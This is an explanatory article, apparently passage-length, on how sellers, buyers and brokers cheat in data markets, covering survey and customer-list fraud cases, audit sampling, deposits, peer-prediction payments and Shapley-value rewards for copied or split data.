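# Cheating and Collusion in Data Markets, and the Power of the Mediator

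## The parties to a data trade and how each can cheat

A data market is any arrangement in which people or organisations buy and sell data, or results computed from data. Some of these markets are public websites, such as AWS Data Exchange and Snowflake Marketplace, where firms list datasets for sale. Others are private chains of contracts, which the patients or shoppers described in the data may never hear of. A typical trade has a seller, a buyer and a mediator between them. Each can make money by cheating, alone or with one of the others. The mediator has the best opportunities because it often knows what both sides want and will pay, while neither side knows much about the other.

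### Who trades, and what they trade

*A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) divides the roles more finely. A data owner holds the rights to the data and becomes a seller by selling some of it. A broker arranges trades, acting as a buyer to the sellers and a seller to the buyers. A marketplace is the platform where they meet, and it may also store the data and police the trades. One firm can hold several of these roles, and a seller and a buyer can trade without a broker. The word "mediator" covers both brokers and platforms, because what matters for cheating is that they stand between the two sides.

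Mediators can be very large. IQVIA's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the health-data company's annual filing with the US securities regulator, reports that it has about 150,000 data suppliers and receives roughly 120 billion healthcare records a year. The company sells information on about 90% of the world's pharmaceuticals, measured by 2024 sales. A single supplier presumably has little chance of learning on its own what IQVIA's customers pay.

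The simplest product is the raw dataset, which the buyer pays for and receives as a file. A second product is the query answer, where the data stays where it is and the buyer pays for the answer to a question, such as how many packs of a drug one town bought in March. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (2026) notes that Snowflake Marketplace lets providers charge by the query or by the row. The newest product is the model update, a list of small corrections to a machine-learning model's internal numbers, which a seller computes from its own records and sends instead of the records. Hospitals and drug companies already pool updates, according to *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2025). In the MELLODDY consortium, ten competing pharmaceutical companies jointly trained models on their private libraries of compounds. But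 such groups share costs by agreement, and nobody yet runs a large market where sellers are paid for each update.

The opportunities for cheating depend on the product. A file is the easiest of these products to inspect and to steal. A buyer of query answers never sees the rows and has to trust that the answers were computed correctly. Updates are even harder to judge, because only the seller sees the records behind them.

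### Three pharmacies, one broker, two drug makers

A small example illustrates most of the ways to cheat. Three pharmacies, A, B and C, each hold 10,000 dispensing records for the same month. Each record lists the drug, dose, date, district and patient's age band, but not the patient's name. A broker combines the three files and offers the combined file to two drug makers, X and Y. Exclusive access to it would be worth $10,000 to X and $8,000 to Y. The broker keeps 10% of the price as commission, and the pharmacies split the rest.

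The prices are fictional, but chains like this exist. *Blockchain Enabled Data Marketplace* (Banerjee and Ruj, 2018) gives the example of local medicine shops that sell through an aggregator to an online medicine portal. In the United States, a similar trade reached the Supreme Court in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. According to a summary of the case by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Supreme Court Strikes Vermont Data Mining Law and Protects Pharmaceutical Marketing* (2011), pharmacies sell records of doctors' prescribing to data miners. The data miners write reports for drug manufacturers, whose sales staff use them to target physicians.

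### Why data is easy to cheat with

Pharmacy A can copy its file in a second, at no cost, so it can sell the same rows twice, the second time under another shop's name. Buyers can copy too. If X buys the file and passes a copy to Y for $4,000, the pharmacies lose any chance of selling to Y. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that, without special legal protection, a single purchaser can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost.

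Data is also non-rivalrous, so one party's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A thief who copies a database leaves the original intact, so nothing is missing for the owner to notice. Non-rivalry also makes promises of exclusivity hard to verify. Zhang and colleagues point out that a dataset can lose value to one user when a competitor also has it. If a broker promises X sole use and then secretly sells to Y, X is worse off but can't tell from its own file, which is unchanged.

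A buyer also cannot tell what a piece of information is worth before having it, and by then has in effect acquired it for nothing. Arrow called this a "fundamental paradox". He added that the problem would vanish if sellers could keep property rights in the *use* of information, but doubted that any law could secure such rights completely. Buyers who cannot look first may rely on the average value of information of that kind.

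Sellers can profit from bad data when buyers cannot tell it from good data. Suppose that half the files on offer are accurate and worth $10,000 to X, while the other half contain so many invented rows that they are worth $2,000. X cannot tell them apart and will pay at most the average, $6,000, for either. The seller of a padded file then gets up to $4,000 more than it is worth, and an honest seller whose costs exceed $6,000 has no reason to stay in the market. (Arrow made a different complaint, that the same information is worth different amounts to different users, so buyers who go by averages end up with the wrong information.) Bad data is common enough to make this a practical concern. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of six brokers who worked with Facebook's advertising system, which found that more than 40% of the attributes the brokers sold were inaccurate, though not necessarily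 fraudulent.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets*, describe two common ways to find out what a dataset is worth before the sale. The seller can measure how well the data performs on the buyer's task and report the score, but the buyer cannot check the score and the seller can inflate it. Alternatively, the seller can hand over the data for testing, but then the buyer has the data before paying for it. A mediator whom both sides trust could run the test, but Peng and colleagues object that such a party is often unavailable. Some newer proposals use software to inspect the goods instead. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, analyse AI agents that inspect an invention inside protected hardware and settle the payment there, so that the buyer learns nothing it has not paid for.

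### Setting a price by auction

The broker does not know that the file is worth $10,000 to X, and X has a reason to understate its value if asked. A second-price auction deals with this. Each drug maker submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If both bid their true values, X wins with $10,000 and pays $8,000. The broker takes $800, and the pharmacies share the remaining $7,200, or $2,400 each in an even split.

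Bidding the true value is X's best plan whatever Y does, because X's bid determines whether X wins but not what X pays. If X bid $9,000, it would still win and pay $8,000. If X bid $7,000, it would lose to Y and miss a $2,000 profit. Bidding too high can also hurt X. If Y had bid $11,000, a bid of $12,000 would have won X the file at a $1,000 loss. Zhang and colleagues report that data-market research widely uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which extends the same idea to several items at once.

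An auction also requires scarcity, and data is not naturally scarce. If sharing the data did not reduce its value, the broker could post a price of $8,000 and sell to both drug makers for a total of $16,000. A single exclusive licence makes sense when sharing destroys enough of the value. If each drug maker would pay only $3,500 for a file that its rival also holds, two sales bring in $7,000, less than the $8,000 from the exclusive auction. The argument for honest bidding also assumes that X and Y bid independently and that the operator reports the second bid truthfully. X cannot check the second bid, because it sees only a bill for $8,000.

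### Who can cheat whom

Banerjee and Ruj tested their own trading protocol by working through how each party could cheat alone and how each pair could cheat together. They considered one seller, one buyer and one mediator, so their list leaves out rings, in which several sellers or several buyers act together. Adding seller rings and buyer rings to their six cases gives eight.

| Who cheats | What they do | Who loses | Stage that exposes it |
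|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Invents records, sells copies under a second name, or delivers something other than the sample | Buyers, and honest sellers whose share shrinks | Checking the data; paying sellers; delivery |
| Buyer | Bids low through false identities, pieces together a dear answer from cheap ones, or falsely claims that the file was faulty | Sellers, and the mediator's commission | Charging buyers; delivery |
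| Mediator | Gives the two sides different prices, alters messages, or resells the data | Sellers and buyers | Overseeing the mediator, by comparing both sides' records |
| Seller and mediator | The seller bribes the mediator to approve poor data | Buyers and honest sellers | A second check by somebody independent |
| Seller and buyer | Trade privately to avoid commission, or stage sham sales to build a reputation | The mediator; later buyers whom the sham sales mislead | Payment records, for sham sales; a private deal may leave no trace on the platform |
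| Mediator and buyer | The mediator leaks the data or the rival's bid | Sellers and the rival buyer | Charging buyers; delivery |
| Ring of sellers | Submit matching data so that each makes the others look reliable, or agree on a minimum price | Honest sellers and buyers | Comparing sellers with one another |
| Ring of buyers | Agree that one will hold back its bid | Sellers, and the mediator's commission | Comparing bids across many auctions |

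The sources disagree about how much two parties gain by colluding rather than cheating separately. Banerjee and Ruj conclude that collusion gives a seller and a mediator no new method of attack, since an honest buyer will check the goods and complain. *D2M* (2025), a design for a marketplace without a central operator, treats the same pair as a serious threat. In its model, a seller submits poor data and bribes one of the computers that score submissions. Payment is proportional to the quality score, so a bribe that raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9 triples the seller's income.

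The disagreement depends on what the buyer can check. Drug maker X can easily confirm that a file has 30,000 rows and the right columns, but the file alone can't show whether anybody dispensed those drugs, so X has to rely on someone else's word. Bribery is profitable wherever a buyer relies on someone's word, as buyers of dispensing records usually do.

A single seller can use false identities to act as a colluding group. In an example from Song and colleagues, a hospital buys model updates from several clinics, but two of the clinics are really one operator, who is paid twice. Similarly, suppose pharmacy C is really pharmacy A under another name, with a copy of A's file. A then receives $4,800 of the $7,200, and B receives $2,400. If A had sold only under its own name, each would have received $3,600. Song and colleagues also consider cheating by the hospital, which supplies the reference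 the broker uses to judge each update and can distort it to exclude sellers it dislikes.

### The mediator's two sources of power

The central problem is that a mediator who hosts the whole trade, with no contact between buyer and seller, can "equivocate and forge" for money, as Banerjee and Ruj put it. To equivocate is to tell two parties different things about the same trade, and to forge is to make up or alter a message or record. Suppose the broker bills X $8,000 but tells the pharmacies that the file sold for $6,000. It deducts its 10% from the false price, pays the pharmacies $5,400 and keeps $2,600, where an honest broker would keep $800. X has a genuine invoice and the pharmacies have a believable statement, so nothing looks wrong until someone compares the two.

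A mediator can have two separate powers. The first comes from seeing both sides. A broker that knows X would pay $10,000 and each pharmacy would settle for $1,000 can buy for $3,000 and sell for $9,900 without lying. The second comes from controlling the messages, even without knowing their contents. A courier who carries sealed bids can fail to deliver Y's, leaving X as the only bidder. X then pays nothing if the auction has no minimum price.

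A safeguard against one power may do little about the other. A phone call between X and pharmacy A would expose the false $6,000, but the broker would still know the most X was willing to pay. Encryption would hide the bids from the broker but would not stop it from failing to pass one on. The powers also reinforce each other, since a broker that knows what the pharmacies expect knows which false price they will believe.

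Banerjee and Ruj present all this as an observation about incentives. They mention Facebook's misreporting of video metrics as a case in which a mediator gained from false figures, but they do not estimate how often mediators cheat or how much they take.

### Trusted and untrusted markets

Many designs avoid these difficulties by assuming that some participants are honest. Zhang and colleagues distinguish trusted from untrusted markets by whether a data owner might tamper with its own data. In either kind of market, an owner may read everything it receives during a trade. Pharmacy A, for example, might study whatever the broker sends back. In an untrusted market, an owner may also tamper, usually to raise its payment, so Pharmacy A might add 5,000 fake prescriptions before uploading.

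That definition concerns owners only. Elsewhere in the survey, untrusted markets also include brokers who trade personal data without consent or create fake products, and buyers who pass on what they bought. The survey also uses the term "trusted broker" for one that can safely hold everybody's raw data. It therefore helps to ask who trusts whom in any design, and with what. A market can be well defended against lying pharmacies while the broker reads every file and sets every price. Peng and colleagues remove the broker from their own design but assume the buyer is honest. Song and colleagues drop that assumption.

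## Checking that a seller's data is genuine

For about a decade, two American market-research firms sold survey answers that their staff, relatives and friends had made up. Op4G, in New Hampshire, and Slice MR, in Illinois, kept panels of people who would take surveys for small payments. A client who wanted to survey patients with a particular disease, for example, paid one of the firms to find them and received the answers as a data file. The client had little way of knowing who had filled in the survey.

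### How Op4G and Slice faked surveys

Ryan Stoudt, a sales executive at both firms, accepted the following account of the scheme in his *Plea Agreement* (2025) at the U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire. In 2014 three Op4G executives, Frank Hayden, Frank Nappo and Daniel Harriman, agreed to raise revenue by fabricating answers. They and others recruited people, whom they called "ants", to take the same survey repeatedly, posing as a different respondent each time. The ants lived in the United States, Serbia, India, Brazil and elsewhere, and the firms paid them for each survey. Each ant had a spreadsheet tab of unique links, which let one person enter a survey many times.

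Clients threw out surveys that were finished too quickly or that kept coming from one internet address, and they asked screening questions to exclude people outside the target group. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, in *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* (2025), the conspirators coached the ants to get past these checks, telling them how to answer the screening questions, how long to stay on a survey and how to hide their real internet addresses. In March 2020 Stoudt emailed colleagues about a survey of adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis, which paid $6. He had tried it himself and reckoned it took two or three minutes. He also listed the kinds of patient the client wanted, from people now taking a biologic drug to people who had a prescription and had never tried to fill it.

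The firms sometimes mixed the ants' answers with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". Mixing makes a file look more natural, and a client who finds a few bad rows still can't tell which of the others are genuine.

Between 2014 and the start of 2025, the two firms billed more than $10 million for work that contained fake answers. Over the last six years, such work brought in about 90% of their revenue, though the share of answers that were fake may have been lower. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* reports at least 64 alleged victims, including Google and Seattle Children's Hospital.

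None of the clients' checks ended the fraud. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026) credits Kristen Tripphahn with discovering the scheme about six months after she joined Op4G as chief operating officer in February 2022. Slice kept billing for more than two years after that. Prosecutors charged eight people in April 2025. *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, reports that Hayden, Harriman and Stoudt pleaded guilty in early 2026. The court scheduled their sentencings for May and June. Nappo pleaded guilty later in the year. Each faces up to 20 years in prison, and Stoudt accepted joint liability for at least $9.5 million in restitution. When Retraction Watch covered the case in August 2026, it mentioned guilty pleas but no sentences.

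Researchers are still working out which studies the fraud affected. In June 2026 a cancer journal retracted a 2023 study of how social media supports young adults with cancer, after its authors lost confidence in the data. The study's lead author, Allison Lazard, had already withdrawn another paper in September 2025. The notice for that paper, *Retraction* (2025) by the JMIR Editorial Office, cited alleged fraud by an unnamed survey contractor. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had used Op4G for a federally funded project on measuring mindfulness. An FBI agent told him that some of the firm's data was real, but that nobody could say how much of his was. Victorson's team discarded all of it and collected the data again. Retraction Watch reports that the numbers changed slightly but the main findings held.

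### An invented customer list and AI-written work

In 2021 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $175 million for Frank, a company that helped students apply for financial aid. Its founder, Charlie Javice, had told the bank that Frank had 4.25 million users. The real figure was about 300,000, according to *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025). When the bank asked for proof, Javice told Frank's director of engineering to generate a list of artificial users. The director refused, so Javice hired an outside data scientist to do it.

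The bank had an outside firm, Acxiom, verify this list. Javice had objected on privacy grounds to showing it to the bank, and Today's General Counsel's *Maybe They Are Avatars* describes using Acxiom as a compromise. Acxiom confirmed that the list had more than 4.25 million rows, and that every row had something in the first name, last name, email address and phone number fields. It did not establish that the people existed or had ever used Frank. American Banker's *JPMorgan thought BofA wanted to buy Javice's firm, banker says* reports that the bank heard the data was "consistent" with Javice's figures, and that Javice texted a JPMorgan executive, "Exact count match as expected".

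JPMorgan could have tested the data more thoroughly. An Acxiom executive testified that the bank had twice turned down chances to verify the user numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Chose Not to Verify Javice's User Data, Witness Says* (2025). The check that the bank did buy cost $1,695, Fortune (2025) reported. An expert for Javice's co-defendant called it "surprisingly limited". The defence had an interest in blaming the bank, and the jury convicted both defendants, but the description seems fair. The data scientist had noticed that the same schools and hometowns recurred too often. In emails that Fortune (2023) quotes from JPMorgan's lawsuit, he warned Javice that this "would look fishy" to an auditor.

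Even if all 300,000 real users were on the list, about 93% of the rows were false, so checking two at random would have had a 99.5% chance of finding at least one false row. Javice also bought a list of 4.5 million real students for $105,000, or about two cents each, and later passed it off to JPMorgan as Frank's user data. Checking that these students existed might not have exposed the fraud. The check would have had to ask whether they had signed up with Frank.

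AI has since made fabrication easier for people who sell their own judgement. OpenAI wants human opinions of its chatbot's responses, so it relies on thousands of contractors to read, rate and correct them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that the companies employing these contractors had dismissed several for handing in AI-generated work. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox spoke to, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

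### Auditing a random sample

A buyer who can check individual records against an outside source rarely needs to check many. If a share f of the records is false and the buyer picks n at random, each pick is genuine with probability 1 − f. All n are genuine with probability (1 − f)^n, so the buyer finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose pharmacy A from the earlier example invented 500 of its 10,000 dispensing records. Then f is 5%, and a sample of 60 catches at least one false record about 95% of the time. The sample size needed depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the size of the file, so 60 would do almost as well for a million records with the same false share. If A invented only 100 records, the auditor would need about 300 checks for the same 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, n should be about 3 divided by the smallest share of false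 records that the buyer cares about. A clean sample of 60 shows only that the false share is probably below 5%, so the file may still contain some false records.

The auditor must choose the sample after A has handed over the file. Otherwise A can make sure that the 60 records in it are good. The auditor also needs to check the records against a source that A doesn't control. The records carry no names, so the auditor can't telephone the patients, but an insurer's claims could confirm individual prescriptions, and a wholesaler's invoices could at least show whether A bought enough of the drug.

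Real checks miss some false records and flag some honest ones. If the insurer's files expose only half of the false records, the chance that 60 checks catch a 5% fraud falls from 95% to 78%, and the auditor needs about 120 checks to get back to 95%. False alarms can be worse. If 1% of honest records fail the check because of typing errors or late claims, a sample of 60 contains at least one failure 45% of the time, so a rule that punishes any failure would punish nearly half of all honest pharmacies. A rule that tolerates two failures and punishes three or more would punish only about 2% of them, but it would catch the 5% fraud only about 70% of the time. A larger sample can reduce both kinds of error, but it costs more.

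### How large a deposit deters cheating

A market can make sellers post a deposit that they forfeit if an audit catches them. Let G be what a seller gains from false records when nobody notices, p the chance of being caught and D the deposit. A seller who is caught loses both the gain and the deposit. On average, cheating then brings in (1 − p)G − pD, which is a loss whenever

D > G(1 − p)/p.

Pharmacy A receives $2,400 for 10,000 records, or 24 cents each. Inventing 500 of them brings in $120. With a 95% chance of being caught, a deposit of about $6 is enough to make that unprofitable. But A can choose how much to cheat, and a smaller fraud is harder to catch. Fortunately it also earns less. If V is the price of the file, a fraud of share f gains Vf, and the deposit needed is

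Vf(1 − f)^n / (1 − (1 − f)^n).

The denominator of this fraction equals f times the sum 1 + (1 − f) + ... + (1 − f)^(n−1). Each of the sum's n terms is larger than (1 − f)^n, so the whole expression is always less than V/n. For a $2,400 file and 60 checks, a $40 deposit deters fraud of any size.

The deposit is so small because the auditor checks every file. If the auditor checks only one file in ten, A's best fraud is to invent the whole file, since even a crude fake goes unchecked nine times out of ten. Deterring that takes a deposit of nine times the price, or $21,600, which a small pharmacy may be unable to post. Holding back the payment until after the audit doesn't solve this, because most files are never audited. Auditing more often, with smaller samples, is usually more practical.

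The same arithmetic applies to punishment by the courts. Restitution of $9.5 million on more than $10 million of tainted billing does little more than take back the gain. If that were the only penalty, a fraudster with any chance of escaping would still profit on average. The threat of prison therefore has to provide the deterrence that a deposit would, but prosecutors took about 11 years to bring charges.

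### Paying sellers for agreeing with one another

Some data, such as ratings of how helpful a chatbot's reply was, has no outside record to check against. Peer prediction instead pays each seller according to how well its data predicts another seller's. If both sellers observe the same world, their honest reports should be related, unlike invented ones.

Yiling Chen, Yiheng Shen and Shuran Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, turned this into a payment for whole datasets. Their rule divides the probability of seeing the two sellers' datasets together by the probability of seeing them together if they were unrelated. The payment rises with the logarithm of that ratio. When both sellers are honest, the average logarithm is the mutual information between the datasets, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

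The rule works because the logarithm splits into two parts. The first is the log of the probability of the other seller's data before anyone saw mine, which I can't affect. The second is the log of its probability given my report. In effect, my report is a forecast of the other seller's data, and statisticians have long known that scoring forecasts by the log of the probability rewards honest ones. False data produces a worse forecast and, on average, a lower payment.

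Suppose two sellers answer many yes/no questions, half of which have the true answer yes. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Unrelated answers would agree half the time, so a match is 0.68/0.50 = 1.36 times as likely as it would be by chance, and a mismatch is 0.32/0.50 = 0.64 times as likely. The score for each question is the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is 0.31 for a match and −0.45 for a mismatch. An honest seller averages 0.07 per question, while one who guesses at random averages −0.07.

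This guarantee requires the buyer to know the statistical model that links the sellers' data, since the probabilities are meaningless without it. The sellers' mistakes must also be independent once the truth is fixed. Even then, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning it is a seller's best plan if the other seller is honest too.

### A market for averages

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, object that earlier work on truthful reporting assumes a payer with a large budget without explaining where the money comes from. In their market, all the money comes from buyers, who want to know the average of a quantity that follows a bell curve. Sellers can measure this quantity at a known cost per measurement, and a broker assigns the work, sells the results and shares out the revenue.

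The broker asks the cheapest seller for all but one of the measurements and the second-cheapest for the last one. It then penalises both according to the squared gap between their averages. Buying every measurement from the cheapest seller would cost least, but that seller could then invent every number, because the broker would have nothing to compare them with.

Suppose that drug maker X wants to know the average daily dose that patients take of some drug. Individual doses vary with a standard deviation of 10 milligrams. Pharmacy A can obtain a measurement for $1 and pharmacy B for $1.50, and the ideal total is 101. The broker asks A for 100 and B for one. A's payment has these parts:

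- its costs of $100, plus a share of the market's surplus;
- a penalty of $100 for each squared milligram of the gap;
- a fixed credit of $10,100, which is the average penalty when both are honest.

The credit is necessary because averages of genuine data also differ by chance, especially when one of them comes from a single patient. If A is honest, the credit cancels the penalty on average, so A covers its costs and receives its share.

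The $100 rate makes 100 measurements A's best choice. If A collected only 50 and padded the file, it would save $50, but its average would be less precise and the expected penalty would rise by $100. If it collected 200, it would spend another $100 to reduce the expected penalty by $50. Inventing all the data would be even worse, because a seller who has no idea of the true average could be wrong by any amount.

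Chen and colleagues prove that A and B each do best by collecting what the broker asked for and reporting it truthfully, if the other does the same. They also prove that no rule can make honest collection A's best plan regardless of what B does, because A can invent data for free if B collects nothing. Finally, they prove that any rule under which sellers report truthfully in equilibrium must lose the difference between the two sellers' costs, which is 50 cents in the example.

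The drawback is that the payments vary widely. If B's one patient takes an unusual dose, A loses money. In the example, the standard deviation of A's payment is about $14,300, for work that costs $100. The design allows negative payments, so A could do the work honestly and still owe the broker thousands of dollars. Chen and colleagues note that splitting the work evenly reduces the variation when sellers have equal costs. If A and B both charged $1 and took 50 measurements each, the standard deviation would fall to about $140. In a real market, it would probably be worth using a somewhat more expensive second seller to get steadier payments.

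The proof also assumes that sellers know nothing about the average beforehand, which is unlikely for pharmacists. If A could already guess the average dose to within about 1.4 milligrams, it would do better to invent 100 numbers around that guess than to pay for measurements.

Finally, the broker has to be honest. Only the broker sees both datasets and knows the gap between them. Buyers pay more when the gap is small, and sellers receive less when it is large. A dishonest broker could tell X that the datasets matched perfectly, tell A that they were far apart, and keep thousands of dollars. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming a trusted broker who seeks no profit.

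### How colluding sellers defeat these rules

Sellers can cheat rules that reward agreement by agreeing in advance on what to report. If A and B both report an average dose of 20 milligrams without measuring anything, the gap is zero, so A keeps the whole $10,100 credit, along with $100 for costs it never had.

The problem is clearer with yes/no questions. A simple rule pays a seller for agreeing with a partner on questions that both answered, and subtracts how often their answers agree on unrelated questions. Because of the subtraction, two sellers who always say yes earn 1 − 1 = 0, since they agree on everything. Two honest sellers who are 80% accurate earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. But if two sellers secretly share a list of random answers, they agree on every shared question and on only half of the unrelated ones. They then earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, almost three times as much as the honest sellers,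 without reading any of the questions.

The table gives the average score per question under this rule and under the logarithmic one.

| What the seller does | Agreement rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly, with an honest partner | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Guesses at random, with an honest partner | 0 | −0.07 |
| Reverses every answer, with an honest partner | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Always says yes, and so does the partner | 0 | 0.31 |
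| Shares a list of random answers with the partner | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Under the logarithmic rule, colluders earn more than four times the honest score, and they don't even need a list.

The buyer can restore honesty by including questions whose answers it already knows, if the sellers cannot tell which ones they are. A seller with a random list gets half of these right, and an honest seller gets 80%. Paying the ordinary rate for them is not enough. If 5% of the questions are known, and each pays 0.50 for a correct answer and deducts 0.50 for a wrong one, each would have to count about 20 times as much as an ordinary question before honesty paid better. Using the known questions as a test that sellers must pass to keep the deposit is cheaper. If the buyer hides 40 of them and requires 26 correct answers, an honest seller fails less than 1% of the time, and a seller with a random list passes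 only about 4% of the time.

Random pairing also helps, but only in large markets. If the buyer picks each seller's partner at random after the answers are in, a colluder earns 0.50 when the partner belongs to the ring and nothing when the partner is honest. Collusion then pays only if more than 36% of the possible partners are in the ring. Among 11 sellers, a ring of four averages 0.15 each and would earn more by being honest, but a ring of five averages 0.20. With three pharmacies, any two can profit by colluding, averaging 0.25 each. These figures leave out the work that colluders save, and that saving makes smaller rings worthwhile.

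A third remedy is to compare each seller's data with a source that has no reason to cooperate with the seller. A wholesaler's delivery records are a better check on pharmacy A's data than pharmacy B's file, as long as A can't bribe the wholesaler to alter them (bribery of people who check data is discussed further under collusion). The source's errors should also be independent of the seller's, because two pharmacies that use the same faulty software will agree with each other and both be wrong.

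Known questions and random pairing both fail to catch a ring that does some real work. If one pharmacy answers honestly and the other copies, both pass the test at 80% accuracy and still earn 0.50 whenever they are paired. The buyer gets genuine data but pays for it twice, which the rules for dividing payment have to address.

### Detecting AI-written submissions

Chatbots let sellers match each other's answers without conspiring. Two contractors who separately ask the same chatbot the same question may well submit the same answer, and a rule that rewards agreement will pay both of them for it. Their mistakes also coincide, which violates peer prediction's assumption of independence.

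Software for detecting AI-written text is a weak defence. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids people who review OpenAI contractors' work to use such detectors: "They are not reliable." Reviewers look instead for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not reveal what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide it. This is sensible, because Op4G's ants got past clients' checks by knowing what the clients looked for. The dismissals show that reviewers catch some people, but not how many others get through or how many honest workers lose their jobs by mistake.

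Surveys face a similar problem. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. It is less clear how often anyone uses such tools on real surveys. A study listed in a Retraction Watch weekly round-up found that chatbots were "not yet" infiltrating online survey data. Clients would be unwise to count on that lasting, since a person paid to fake responses costs a few dollars per survey and a chatbot costs much less.

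Looking for signs of AI also misses people who cheat without using AI. Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes rated responses at random, or deliberately chose the worst one, to sabotage the training. Random ratings contain no telltale words or punctuation. Hidden questions with known answers would expose them, along with any chatbot that gets the answers wrong. Checking factual records against outside evidence works no matter how the seller faked them. A chatbot can write a plausible prescription for pharmacy A, but the insurer would have no matching claim on file.

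## Paying sellers when data can be copied and identities faked

An even split of the money rewards sellers for opening extra accounts, as the pharmacy example showed, and paying by the row rewards them for copying rows. Researchers therefore usually propose paying each seller for what its data adds to everyone else's, measured by a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. This is fairer than an even split, but sellers can also exploit it by copying data or using false names.

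### The Shapley value

Imagine that the sellers join the market one at a time, in random order, and that each receives the value its data adds to the data already there. The Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. With n sellers, seller i receives

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here S is a group of sellers that does not include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the value of its combined data. The sum runs over every such group. The fraction containing factorials is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

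With two sellers there are two orders. Suppose a drug maker would pay $6,000 for pharmacy A's file alone, $4,000 for B's alone and $8,000 for both, since the files overlap. A adds $6,000 if it comes first and $4,000 if it comes second, so it receives the average, $5,000. B adds $4,000 if it comes first and $2,000 if it comes second, so it receives $3,000. The two payments add up to $8,000, ignoring the broker's commission.

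The Shapley value is the only rule that pays out exactly the total value, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing for data that never adds anything, and pays each seller for two tasks the sum of what it would pay for them separately. A simpler rule would pay each seller what the buyer would lose if that seller left. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, point out that two sellers with identical files would then get nothing, because the buyer could do without either one.

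In the market that Agarwal and colleagues design, shops might sell counts of passers-by to a logistics company that wants to forecast demand. The market trains a model on the pooled data, and v is the accuracy of its predictions. Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model for every possible group of sellers, or more than a billion models for 30 sellers. Agarwal and colleagues estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which sellers could be added. If extra data never makes the model worse, about 1,400 orders are enough to estimate all 30 payments with errors of at most 5% of the total value, with 95% confidence, though this still requires training up to 42,000 models.

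### Copying and splitting

Suppose that A and B hold identical data worth 1 in total. Whoever comes first adds all the value, and each comes first half the time, so each receives 1/2. If A submits a copy under a second name, each of the three names comes first a third of the time and receives 1/3, so A collects 2/3. With nine extra names, A would collect 10/11.

Copying pays less when the data overlaps only partly. In the $8,000 example, one copy raises A's income from $5,000 to $5,333, and more copies can never raise it above $6,000, the value of A's file on its own. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that this limit holds in general for data with diminishing returns, where an exact copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. Under the Shapley value, copying such data never lowers a seller's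 total income, and the first copy adds the most. Sellers therefore gain the most from copying in markets where many of them hold much the same data.

*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) considers a packager who copies other people's data and resells it. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the packager's share grows with each copy while the creators' share shrinks. The paper's alternative counts creators' contributions before packagers', so a packager receives only the value it adds to the original data. This works only if the market has a reliable record of who came first, which is one purpose of the registries discussed under delivery.

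Splitting works in the opposite situation, where data is worth more in combination. Suppose a drug maker wants to know whether patients refill their prescriptions on time. It needs A's file of first prescriptions and B's file of refills, and neither is useful alone. Whoever comes last completes the set and adds the full value of 1. Each seller comes last half the time, so each receives 1/2. A then splits its file into drugs and dates and sells the two parts under separate names. The buyer now needs all three files. Each name comes last a third of the time, so A, with two names, again collects 2/3.

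If n sellers are all indispensable and one of them splits into k indispensable parts, its income rises by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1). With ten sellers and five false names, the factor is about 3.6. Splitting gives the seller more chances to come last, whereas copying gives it more chances to come first.

Splitting can also be profitable when no file is indispensable. If the value of data grows with the square root of the number of rows, and A and B have files of equal size, A can sell its file in two halves and raise its share from 50% to about 54% at almost no cost.

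### Discounting similar data

Agarwal and colleagues discourage copying by cutting the pay of any seller whose data resembles someone else's. They multiply each name's Shapley value by

exp(−λ × total similarity to the other names' data),

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 for an exact match. Setting λ to ln 2 (about 0.69) halves the payment for each identical file in the market.

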